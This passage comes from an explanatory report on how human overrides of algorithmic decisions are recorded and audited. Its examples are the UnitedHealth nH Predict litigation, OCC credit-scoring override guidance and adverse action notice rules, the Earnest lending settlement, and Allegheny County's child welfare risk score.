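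An insurer can have good reasons to compare actual stays with predicted ones, for example to find facilities that are slow to arrange care at home. But once the comparison affects a coordinator's pay or job, she has a reason to keep stays close to the predictions, whatever the patient needs. She can't deny care, but she can schedule an earlier review or refer a doubtful case that she would otherwise have approved.

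The rest of the plaintiffs' public evidence is circumstantial. Most of the patients lost coverage after one to three weeks, and the lawyers argue that this similarity points to nH Predict. But patients with similar injuries may also recover at a similar pace, so comparing each patient's last covered day with nH Predict's prediction for that patient would be far more informative.

The lawyers also cite an October 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee, which they read as showing that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. Because naviHealth took over reviews midway through 2019, its staff and policies could explain the rise just as well as its software could. The figures also include inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals, for which UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict.

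### The two surviving claims

In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims. Ruling on those five would have required him to judge whether UnitedHealth's denials or methods were reasonable, but the Medicare Act overrides state law on how these insurers decide coverage.

The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. A court can compare that promise with what happened without deciding whether any patient needed another week in a nursing facility. The case now depends more on records of who or what made the decisions than on medical questions.

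The law normally requires plaintiffs to complete Medicare's four-level appeals process before suing, but none of these plaintiffs had. Tunheim excused them because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that came close to the final level. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so his ruling is not a finding that UnitedHealth did either of these things.

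The 2025 opinion also records that UnitedHealth "denies any use of nH Predict". That can't be its position now, because its 2026 brief describes in detail how coordinators use the tool. UnitedHealth does deny that anyone uses the tool to refuse cover.

The plaintiffs want compensation partly for the premiums they paid. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for plans that delivered a different kind of claims review from the one promised. On that theory, a member could have lost money even if a careful physician would have denied her the same days of care. In September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

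### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

UnitedHealth wanted discovery to begin with whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to split discovery in September 2025. She went through the plaintiffs' requests one by one in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March.

| Subject | Ordered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
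| The tool | Documents on how it works, what its developers wanted it to do, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Staff guidance | Policies and training for skilled nursing claims since January 2017, and the names of those who train staff to use the tool | Policies for facilities where naviHealth does not use the tool |
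| Staff who depart from predictions | Documents on evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Documents of the company's AI Review Board about nH Predict, its members' names, and material from relevant government investigations | Internal investigations of other algorithms and AI tools |
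| Individual decisions | Names and contact details of the staff involved in ending cover for 300 members | The same for everyone else in the proposed class |

Without the source code, the plaintiffs may never learn why the software estimated 17 days for a particular patient. They don't need to know this for their claim, which is that staff were not free to depart from the estimate.

The order does not mention a log of departures from the prediction. The documents on evaluation and discipline come closest and might lead to one. If naviHealth did score coordinators on how closely their patients' stays matched the prediction, it must have had each patient's predicted and actual length of stay at some point. Elkins did not find that it scored anyone this way. She held only that the documents were relevant, and she left whether nH Predict decides coverage for later in the case.

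UnitedHealth missed the first deadline for producing the documents, 30 March. It cited the volume and complexity of records spanning nearly a decade, according to Hilton in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. The court extended the deadline to 29 April, then granted another short extension.

The case was still far from trial in late 2026. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to seek class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because Elkins later extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose new dates for other steps. In mid-October, Georgetown Law's list of major filings included no ruling on class certification or on whether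 UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

### Thousands of files

The proposed class covers members who "had benefits denied due to Defendants' use of nH Predict". To identify them, the lawyers have to know in which cases the prediction affected the decision, and a single file rarely shows this. In the invented case, the director's entry would read the same whether the director spent an hour reading the woman's notes or only glanced at the number 17.

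A log of many cases could show whether the directors examine each case or just follow the prediction. For example, 1,000 patients might have a predicted stay of 17 days, and 300 of them might have a setback after they arrive, such as an infection, that is recorded in the facility's notes. If the directors examine each case, cover should end later on average for those 300 than for the other 700. If it ends around day 17 for both groups, the setbacks made no difference, and UnitedHealth would have to explain what the directors were reviewing.

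The override rate alone would be less useful. Coverage might end close to the prediction in 90% of cases because directors copy it, but also because the prediction is accurate, facilities plan discharges around it, or coordinators schedule their reviews by it. A high rate of departures could also mislead, because some patients go home early or return to hospital without anyone having reviewed their case. A useful log would therefore record why each stay ended as well as when.

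The record would also need to show the coordinators' decisions. If a coordinator refers a case only when the patient is about to pass her predicted date, the directors see only those patients. Even if the directors reviewed each case carefully, the prediction would still determine whose cover came into question.

The 300 members in Elkins's order provide a smaller version of this evidence. If they are a random sample and the prediction influenced half of the decisions about them, the share in the whole class is probably within about six percentage points of half. The order does not specify how to choose them, and a sample that either side selected for its own purposes could be badly misleading. The order also gives the plaintiffs people to question rather than files to read, although UnitedHealth has separately agreed or offered to produce a sample of members' administrative records.

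Even if coordinators and directors remember little about one patient among hundreds, they should remember what happened to colleagues who often departed from the tool's recommendations. Their testimony could help a court interpret the log, especially if departures became less common after managers introduced a target.

### Reversals on appeal

The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of the UnitedHealth denials that patients appeal are reversed. Today's General Counsel's *UnitedHealth Faces Lawsuit Over AI Use to Deny Medicare Claims* (2025) describes this as a claim that nH Predict "had a 90% error rate", but the plaintiffs' figure covers only appealed denials.

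The original complaint put the share of policyholders who appeal at about 0.2%. At that rate, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, and a reversal rate of 90% would mean 18 successful ones. Nobody has checked the other 9,980 denials:

- share of denials that were wrong = (share appealed × share of those that were wrong) + (share not appealed × share of those that were wrong)

Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the appealed denials contribute only 0.18% (0.002 × 0.9) to the share of all denials that were wrong. Almost nothing is known about whether the unappealed denials were correct, so the total share could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of them were, to 99.98%, if none were.

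The people who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone denied care. Those with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the reversal rate too high as an estimate for all denials. But some of the sickest patients have nobody to file an appeal for them, and they may have had strong cases too. The rate also counts decisions instead of people, so one patient could account for several reversals if UnitedHealth kept issuing new denials to patients who won, as the plaintiffs allege.

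A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. The patient may have sent new medical records, or her condition may have changed. If UnitedHealth paid some claims to end the appeals process, as the plaintiffs also allege, those reversals would reflect its legal strategy.

Even a perfect count of wrongful denials would not measure nH Predict's errors, because the tool estimates a length of stay and a physician decides whether the patient meets Medicare's criteria. Comparing predicted stays with actual ones can also miss errors. A patient whose coverage ends on day 17 will often go home that day because she can't afford to stay, so a 17-day prediction looks right even if she needed another week.

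The alleged reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate. If nearly every denial that an outsider examined was wrong, an insurer acting in good faith would want to know about the rest. It could ask independent physicians to review a random sample of denials, including ones that nobody appealed, without telling them the prediction or the result of any appeal. The physicians could also estimate how many days of care each patient had needed, and someone else could compare those estimates with nH Predict's. For members who lost coverage in late 2019, when the proposed class period begins, this comparison would be possible only if the facility's notes and the original prediction still exist.

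## Credit underwriting overrides and the reasons given to refused applicants

The standard notice that ends a Medicare patient's coverage has no field for a prediction like nH Predict's. By contrast, a US lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its actual reasons, or tell her she can ask for them, even if software made the decision. Bank supervisors have also worked out how to count overrides.

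### Low-side and high-side overrides

A credit-scoring model uses facts from an application and a credit report to give each applicant a score, which ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. Many of these models are statistical formulas, though some lenders now use machine learning. The lender sets a cut-off score, and an underwriter, the employee who assesses applications, may be allowed to depart from it. Approving an applicant who scored below the cut-off is called a low-side override, and refusing one who scored above it is called a high-side override.

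The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, noticed that vendors calculated override rates in different ways. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance for banks and their examiners, recommended these two:

- high-side override rate = refusals above the cut-off ÷ all applicants above the cut-off
- low-side override rate = approvals below the cut-off ÷ all applicants below the cut-off

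Some banks use a band of scores instead of a single cut-off. For example, they might approve applicants who score above 210, refuse those below 190 and send everyone in between to an analyst. These banks commonly left the middle group out of their override figures. The OCC considered this inappropriate and told them to treat the top of the band, 210 in this example, as the cut-off.

The choice can change the low-side override rate a great deal. Suppose 2,500 applicants score below 190 and the bank approves 100 of them, while 500 score within the band and the bank approves 300. The rate is 4% (100 of 2,500) by the bank's own method and 13.3% (400 of 3,000) by the OCC's. Counting the analyst's 300 approvals as overrides is a little artificial, since the model made no clear recommendation on those cases. But analysts have the most freedom inside the band, so a report that omits it leaves out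 the decisions that most need checking.

### Two groups with the same pass rate

Suppose a mortgage lender with a cut-off score of 200 receives 10,000 applications, 6,000 from white applicants and 4,000 from Black applicants. In each group, 70% score 200 or more.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Scored 200 or more | 4,200 | 2,800 |
| Refused despite scoring 200 or more | 126 | 252 |
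| High-side override rate | 3% | 9% |
| Scored below 200 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Approved despite scoring below 200 | 216 | 48 |
| Low-side override rate | 12% | 4% |
| Approved in total | 4,290 (71.5%) | 2,596 (64.9%) |

Without overrides, the lender would have approved 70% of each group. If underwriters had overridden Black applicants' scores at the same two rates as white applicants' scores, 264 more Black applicants would have received loans.

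Most overrides for white applicants were approvals and most for Black applicants were refusals, but a single override rate would hide this difference. Underwriters overrode 642 of the 10,000 scores, or 6.4%. With approvals and refusals combined, the rates for the two groups were fairly close, at 5.7% for white applicants and 7.5% for Black applicants. An undated answer on the trade site BankersOnline repeats a rumour that examiners look for discrimination once a lender overrides more than 10% of scores, but cautions that the written procedures contain no such figure. This lender's overall rate would fall below that threshold.

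Separate rates would give a fair-lending examiner good reason to open the files. The OCC's guidance describes two comparisons. The examiner can start with white applicants approved below the cut-off and look for Black applicants refused with similar scores, or start with Black applicants refused above the cut-off and look for white applicants approved with similar scores. Either way, she then checks whether the refused applicants were as well qualified as the approved ones.

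For example, she might find that an underwriter approved a white applicant with a score of 194 because his savings would cover a year of payments, and refused a Black applicant with a score of 195. If the second file shows similar savings, the lender will have difficulty explaining the different decisions. If it shows none, she still has to find out whether anyone asked the applicant about savings. The OCC warned that lenders can discriminate by helping one applicant to improve an application and not another. If an underwriter asks only the white applicant for bank statements, both files will be accurate and will appear to justify the different decisions. A log of document requests would show the difference in treatment.

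### Other explanations for the gap

The two groups have the same share of applicants above 200, but their scores may still differ. Suppose underwriters are wary of anyone who only just passes, so they refuse 15% of applicants who score from 200 to 219, whatever their race, and 1% of those who score higher.

| Score | White applicants refused | Black applicants refused | Rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
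| 200 to 219 | 90 of 600 | 240 of 1,600 | 15% |
| 220 or more | 36 of 3,600 | 12 of 1,200 | 1% |

These refusals add up to the same 126 and 252 as before, so the high-side rates are still 3% and 9%. But underwriters treated applicants with similar scores alike, and the gap arises because a larger share of the Black applicants who passed scored just above the cut-off. The examiner might still ask why the lender set its cut-off at 200 if its underwriters don't trust a score of 205, but she would have no evidence here that they treated anyone differently because of race.

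If the gap remains among applicants with similar scores, it could reflect factors the model doesn't consider. More of one group may have applied for a loan with a stricter down-payment rule, or through a branch whose manager refuses more people of every race. Differences in income documents or property valuations could also contribute. The examiner can test these explanations if the lender recorded the product, branch and reason for each override. She should be careful, though, because an explanation may itself need explaining, as when the lender has assigned a strict manager to a mostly Black neighbourhood.

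Chance is unlikely to explain a six-point gap among 7,000 applicants, but it could easily explain the whole of such a gap at a single branch. If only 30 Black applicants there scored above the cut-off, one extra refusal would raise their high-side rate by more than three points.

The examiner also has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Federal rules require mortgage lenders to ask applicants about their race and ethnicity, but lenders generally may not ask on other consumer loans. For those loans, examiners have had to estimate race from names and addresses, which makes any comparison less accurate.

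### Codes that a reviewer can check

The OCC divided overrides into three types. A policy override applies a special rule management has set for certain applications. An informational override is based on facts the model lacks, such as large deposits at the bank. An intuitive override is based on "gut feeling". The OCC expected a bank to count each type, report overrides by reason and measure how the resulting loans performed. It also asked banks to specify who may override a score and under what circumstances, and to set maximum override rates.

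A useful code names a fact that somebody else can look for. The codes below are invented.

| Code | Evidence in the file | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Down payment below policy minimum | Amount of the down payment | Whether underwriters applied the rule to everyone |
| Savings cover 12 monthly payments | Bank statements | Whether applicants with similar savings also got loans |
| Error in credit report, since corrected | Correction from the credit bureau | Whether the applicant passes when scored again |
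| Management discretion | Nothing in particular | How often underwriters use the code |

Suppose the mortgage lender's underwriters coded 180 of their 264 low-side approvals as "management discretion", 165 for white applicants and 15 for Black applicants. The lender would know that discretion had mostly helped white applicants, but because the code records no specific fact about an applicant, a reviewer would not know what to look for in the files of refused Black applicants. A senior manager's signature on each approval would show who was responsible but would not make the approvals easier to compare.

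The vague code also prevents the lender from learning which overrides work. Suppose underwriters approved 90 of those 180 loans because of savings and the other 90 on a hunch, and that 4 of the first group and 20 of the second defaulted. With separate codes, the lender would see default rates of 4% and 22%, so it could add savings to the model and stop acting on hunches. With one code, it would see only 24 defaults in 180 loans, about 13%, and couldn't tell which reason led to better approvals.

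Lenders can't use repayment to test high-side overrides in this way, because a refused applicant has no loan on which she could default. A lender might find out whether she later repaid a similar loan elsewhere, but many refused applicants will not have one. Lenders can therefore stay too cautious for longer than they stay too generous, since excessive generosity eventually leads to visible losses.

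Maximum override rates can lead to unfair refusals and hidden overrides. An underwriter who has reached the monthly limit may refuse someone with a good case, or avoid an override by changing an input. If he enters an applicant's irregular overtime as regular income, her score might rise from 194 to 203, and the report will show an ordinary approval. The OCC listed subjective treatment of credit information before scoring as another way lenders could discriminate. To detect such treatment, a reviewer needs the original inputs and a log of who changed them.

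### The guidance in force at the end of 2026

Banks no longer have to follow any of this OCC guidance. On 17 April 2026, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 1997 text, including its appendix on overrides, and the 2011 guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve has replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, according to its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

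Under SR 11-7, banks were to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden decisions turned out. Under that guidance, a high override rate or overrides that consistently improved on the model's results were often a sign that the model needed revision. The new text, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not mention overrides. It discusses "overlays" and adjustments to models and notes that good documentation can help a bank track exceptions. It also recommends user feedback and comparisons of a model's outputs with real outcomes. A bank could base override monitoring on those passages, but an examiner can no longer cite one that explicitly calls for it.

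The new guidance is also narrower and less binding. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and simple rule-based software. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The law on discrimination has changed too. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published amendments to Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of such a characteristic, while disparate impact means that a neutral rule has an unequal effect. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows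 Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that the amended regulation no longer recognises liability for disparate impact. A neutral criterion can still be illegal if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy to intentionally favour or harm a protected group.

The CFPB's amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) describes a suit that fair-housing groups and others filed in May. These plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and both sides will file arguments until January 2027. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), an announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that two more organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October. The amended rule was still in effect on 8 November, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge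 CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

How these changes affect the mortgage example depends on what explains the gap. If underwriters refuse 15% of everyone who scores from 200 to 219, and this mostly affects Black applicants, the complaint is about disparate impact. Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026) reports that the CFPB has closed its disparate impact examinations and investigations. If underwriters approve white applicants at 194 and refuse equally qualified Black applicants at 195 because of their race, that is disparate treatment, which remains illegal. Override records may therefore matter more under the new rule, because a claim about human discretion depends on comparing individual decisions.

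### What lenders must tell refused applicants

Once a lender has everything it normally needs for a decision, it has 30 days to notify the applicant. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant of the right to ask for them. Under the passage of Regulation B quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, the lender can't simply cite its "internal standards or policies" or say that the applicant's score was too low. "Management discretion" would also fail, because it identifies nothing about the application.

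Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant would not see its relevance. It need not explain how the factor counted against her, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

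A different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, sometimes also requires that applicants receive a list of factors that lowered their credit score. That list does not replace the lender's own reasons, because a credit bureau can explain why a score is 640 but not why a particular lender refused a person with that score.

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says lenders cannot justify failing to give reasons by claiming that their model is too complex for them to identify those reasons. *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023), from Consumer Finance Monitor, explains that under the second circular, issued in 2023, lenders cannot rely on the checklist of common reasons in the CFPB's sample forms if it doesn't contain the real reason.

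The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025. The status of the 2023 circular is less certain, and lenders should check it before citing it. In practice, lenders' duties are largely the same with or without the circulars, which interpreted existing law. The commentary to Regulation B still required specific and accurate reasons in August 2026, after the amendments to the regulation had taken effect, and it contains no exception for complex models. European rulings on credit scores, which a later section covers, are based on data-protection law instead.

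For consumer loans, Regulation B also requires lenders to keep the application, the information used to evaluate it and any statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. For most business loans, the period is 12 months. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep the relevant records until the matter ends.

Applicants have five years to sue under the Act, so a lender that keeps files for only 25 months may lawfully have destroyed the relevant one by the time a claim arrives. The period is also barely long enough to evaluate low-side overrides, since the OCC noted that borrowers' creditworthiness often doesn't become apparent until 18 to 24 months after a loan begins. A lender that deletes its files at month 25 could have only a few weeks to connect a default with the reason for the approval.

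### When the model and the underwriter disagree

A woman applies for a car loan and scores 212, above the cut-off of 200, losing most of her points for high credit-card balances. The underwriter refuses her because he can't verify her income. Under the commentary, the lender's reasons must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed, so the notice must list unverifiable income. If the lender's software automatically prints the model's weakest factors, the notice will list her card balances instead. She might spend a year paying them off, apply again with the same payslips and be refused for the same reason.

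The commentary applies the same principle to several other combinations.

| What happened | Reasons the lender must give |
|---|---|
| The lender refuses because of the score alone | Factors scored by the model |
| The applicant passes the model and the underwriter refuses | Factors the underwriter reviewed, even if the model also scored them |
| The score falls in a middle band and the underwriter refuses | Factors from both |
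| An automatic rule, such as one on bankruptcy, leads to refusal | The specific factor in that rule |

The commentary does not directly cover an applicant who fails the model and is then also refused by an underwriter. Suppose the woman had scored 185. If the lender refuses everyone below 200 and the underwriter only processes the letter, she was refused because of her score, and the reasons should come from the model. If the underwriter had the power to approve her, read her file and refused her because of her income, she failed both the model and his review. The middle-band example suggests that the notice should then include reasons from both, up to about four in total.

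A third possibility is that the underwriter had the power to approve her but clicked "agree" without opening the file. The commentary requires the reasons for a human's decision to relate to factors that person actually reviewed, and this underwriter reviewed none. A notice that listed unverifiable income would be inaccurate even if her income was unverifiable. To choose the right reasons, the lender has to know whether the underwriter reviewed the file, and a record of agreement alone will not show that.

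These duties apply only when a lender refuses an applicant or takes some other adverse action. If an underwriter approves someone whose score was too low to pass the model, the lender doesn't owe anyone a statement of reasons. A refused applicant with the same score isn't told about the exception. Only the lender's own codes can show why it was made, and federal guidance no longer specifically calls for those codes.

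### Whether the stated reason caused the refusal

Even an honest lender has some choice about which reasons to report. The commentary allows a lender using a scoring model to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. It also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results.

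The two methods can give different results. In the invented scorecard below, the score is the sum of the points, the cut-off is 200, and the applicant scored 180.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall against just passed | Shortfall against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 62 | 90 | 2 | 30 |
| Card balances | 40 | 46 | 58 | 6 | 18 |
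| Time in current job | 30 | 46 | 50 | 16 | 20 |
| Age of oldest account | 50 | 48 | 54 | none | 4 |

When an applicant is refused for scoring 20 points too low, no single factor accounts for the shortfall unless the lender compares her with other applicants. A lender that compares her with people who just passed would list time in her current job first, while one that compares her with all applicants would list payment history first. Both reasons would be truthful and compliant. The comparison with people who just passed is probably more useful to her, since she wants to know what separates her from approval rather than from the average applicant. If each notice listed three factors, the difference would largely disappear.

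Machine-learning models make the reasons for a refusal harder to identify. In the scorecard, ten more points for time in a job always raise the total by ten. In a more complex model, a short time in a job might matter only for applicants with high balances, so no single column shows its effect. Lenders use approximations to divide the score among the factors, and different approximations can rank the factors differently. A lender can at least test a stated reason by changing that factor and rerunning the model to see whether the score improves.

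Nobody can rerun an underwriter's decision to check why he made it. He may sincerely misremember his reason, or choose an acceptable code to hide one he would not admit. If he refuses a Black applicant for "length of employment", the code may describe her job history accurately and still not be why he refused her. The best evidence of his reason is how he decided other applications. If he approved a dozen white applicants who had similar scores and had been in their jobs for just as short a time, length of employment probably did not cause the refusal.

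### Earnest's exceptions and drop-down menu

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office investigated both overrides and notices at Earnest Operations, a private student loan company. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (10 July 2025). The settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations and terms. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has tested them.

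Earnest's models recommended whether to approve an applicant and at what interest rate. Its written policies required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception. The state alleged that, in practice, underwriters could override both the approval decision and the rate on their own until 2018. An underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm even if their score meant a higher rate. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider but did not explain how to balance them.

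The state also alleged that Earnest had no written policy on how underwriters should make exceptions and no practice for recording them. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments. Some applicants with similar finances received different outcomes. If Earnest had no consistent record of overrides, it could not have calculated reliable override rates for two groups, as in the mortgage example. Comparing stored scores with final decisions would still have shown where they differed, but not who had approved the exception or why.

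The notices had a simpler defect: they could give the wrong reason for a refusal. Employees who manually refused an applicant chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some of Earnest's models scored educational factors, including the applicant's type of degree and the average default rate at her school, but versions of the menu omitted some of these factors. When the real reason was missing, employees picked another. An applicant who had lost points because of her school could therefore receive a letter citing something else. The menus for drug alerts similarly limited what staff could truthfully record, but here the false reason was also sent to the applicant.

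Earnest later used a model to generate reasons for the notices, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the application, without any insight into how that model had reached its result. The employee's answer was a guess, but it might look no different from a recorded reason.

Underwriters' unrecorded discretion may also have shaped a later model. The state alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans partly or wholly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If those decisions included unlabelled exceptions, developers could not easily remove them from the data. A model trained on that data could learn to favour the kinds of applicants underwriters had liked, and the company would then measure new overrides against the model's output.

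The settlement requires Earnest to document every decision in which an underwriter uses judgment and to keep those records for at least four years. For each application, Earnest must also keep a record of the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction, the outcome, any price offered and, if the applicant took the loan, the repayment history. It must also have controls to ensure that overrides do not break discrimination law, and a way to validate each reason it gives on each notice.

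With these data, a reviewer could calculate override rates for prices as well as approvals and compare overridden loans with later defaults. The requirement to record how Earnest used each prediction is unusual and valuable because it shows whether a score influenced a decision. But the settlement does not define what an underwriter must document, and it does not explicitly require the name of the person who approved an exception or a reason specific enough for a reviewer to check. If Earnest's new menu includes "management discretion", an underwriter could record only that phrase as the reason for a low-side override, and no refused applicant would receive a notice revealing the override.

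## Allegheny County's child welfare risk score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score since August 2016 to help staff decide which families to investigate. The county has shared its data with researchers, who have studied thousands of decisions in which staff followed or overrode the score. However, a child welfare office rarely learns what happened in a home it decided not to visit.

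### From a phone call to a default

Suppose a teacher phones the county's hotline about a six-year-old boy who comes to school hungry and unwashed. He lives with his mother and his 11-year-old sister. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse but lets it decide whether to investigate other reports, which mainly concern neglect, as this one does.

A call screener questions the teacher, looks up the family in the county's records and enters the allegations. She then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a regression model that uses data from child welfare, the courts, the jail and other public services. Race is not one of its inputs. For each child, the model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, but the screener sees at most the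 highest score in the household. The boy scores 14 and his sister 19, so the family's score is 19.

According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), if the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child is under 16, the screen displays "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, and the default is an investigation. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, it displays "low-risk protocol" and the default is no investigation. For all other families, the screener sees the number and there is no default. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) give a lower cut-off and a higher minimum age for the low-risk protocol, and note that the county has changed both over time.

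Supervisors make the final decision and can override either default. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, a supervisor must explicitly approve a decision not to investigate a high-risk family, but the protocol requires no such approval to investigate a low-risk one. In the invented case, the screener recommends no investigation after learning that the mother is in hospital and that a grandmother moved in that morning. The supervisor overrides the default.

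The county replaced the first version of the model in November 2018 and was using a third by July 2019. Rittenhouse and colleagues, in an article last revised in May 2026, still call the third version the most recent. The county Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as in use but gives no version number. Most of the research on overrides concerns the first version, so the rates below may not match current practice.

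### What an override leaves in the file

The fullest account of the record comes from *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload*, an unpublished draft about an unnamed county whose procedures closely match Allegheny's. Supervisors there can override a protocol if they "complete the override documentation". The draft does not describe what this documentation must include, so it is unclear whether supervisors have to give a reason that anyone could check. The system also stores the time of the report, the score, the identities of the screener and supervisor, the screener's risk rating (high, medium or low) and recommendation, and the final decision.

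The screener's rating is valuable because, according to Allegheny, screeners enter information about risk and safety before they run the tool. The file therefore shows roughly what the screener thought before seeing the tool's result, which most decision records do not. If she rated the boy's family "low" and still recommended no investigation after the high-risk label appeared, a reader can tell that the label did not change her mind.

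This works only if the log records every later change to the rating. In interviews cited by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) learned that screeners had rerun the tool with slightly different data to work out how it calculated scores. If the log kept only the last run, readers couldn't tell that there had been earlier ones.

Some of those screeners also felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. Requiring paperwork only for overrides probably adds to that reluctance. The next section examines this arrangement at the UK Home Office.

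Even a completed form may omit the real reason for an override. The draft found that staff tended to reject more high-risk reports when the agency was busy and accept more low-risk ones when it was quiet. A supervisor with no investigators free might truthfully write "grandmother in the home", even though she would have ordered a visit anyway in a quieter week. The software could automatically store the number of open investigations with each decision so that a later reader could check for the influence of workload.

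Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to study how they explained departing from the score. The caseworkers mostly disregarded scores in the middle of the range. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the algorithm relied too heavily on past records and lacked context. A supervisor could make that argument about almost any family, whereas a specific reason, such as "Sister's score reflects a foster placement four years ago", would give a reviewer something to look up.

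### How often supervisors overrode the flag

The first version of the software flagged any referral (a report to the hotline) for automatic investigation if a child's predicted risk of removal scored 18 or more. Staff followed 61% of these flags between December 2016 and November 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) and *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) cover different periods and leave out referrals on which staff had no discretion.

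| Source | Period | Flagged referrals investigated | Override rate among flagged referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | August 2016 to December 2017 | 66% | 34% |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | December 2016 to July 2018 | 63% | 37% |
| Allegheny County Department of Human Services | December 2016 to November 2018 | 61% | 39% |

Staff called these flags "mandatory" screen-ins. An older county web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, states that the allegations in such a call "must be investigated". Supervisors overrode more than a third of the flags, but a parent would not have guessed this from the page.

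The unpublished draft gives an override rate of 36% for 2017 to 2022, but that rate measures something different. The draft uses a score of 15 as the dividing line for all referrals, so it counts an investigation of a family that scored 14 as an override, even though the county's software had made no recommendation. The OCC's treatment of the middle band in credit scoring had a similar effect.

### Wrong scores on the screen

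Every figure in the table comes from a period when the software was showing some wrong scores because database queries were returning zeros for facts such as a family's earlier contacts with child welfare. Cheng and Chouldechova date the repair to February 2019. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were more often too low than too high.

The fault created a natural experiment that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score that staff saw with the score the model would have produced from correct data. Their sample contained 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

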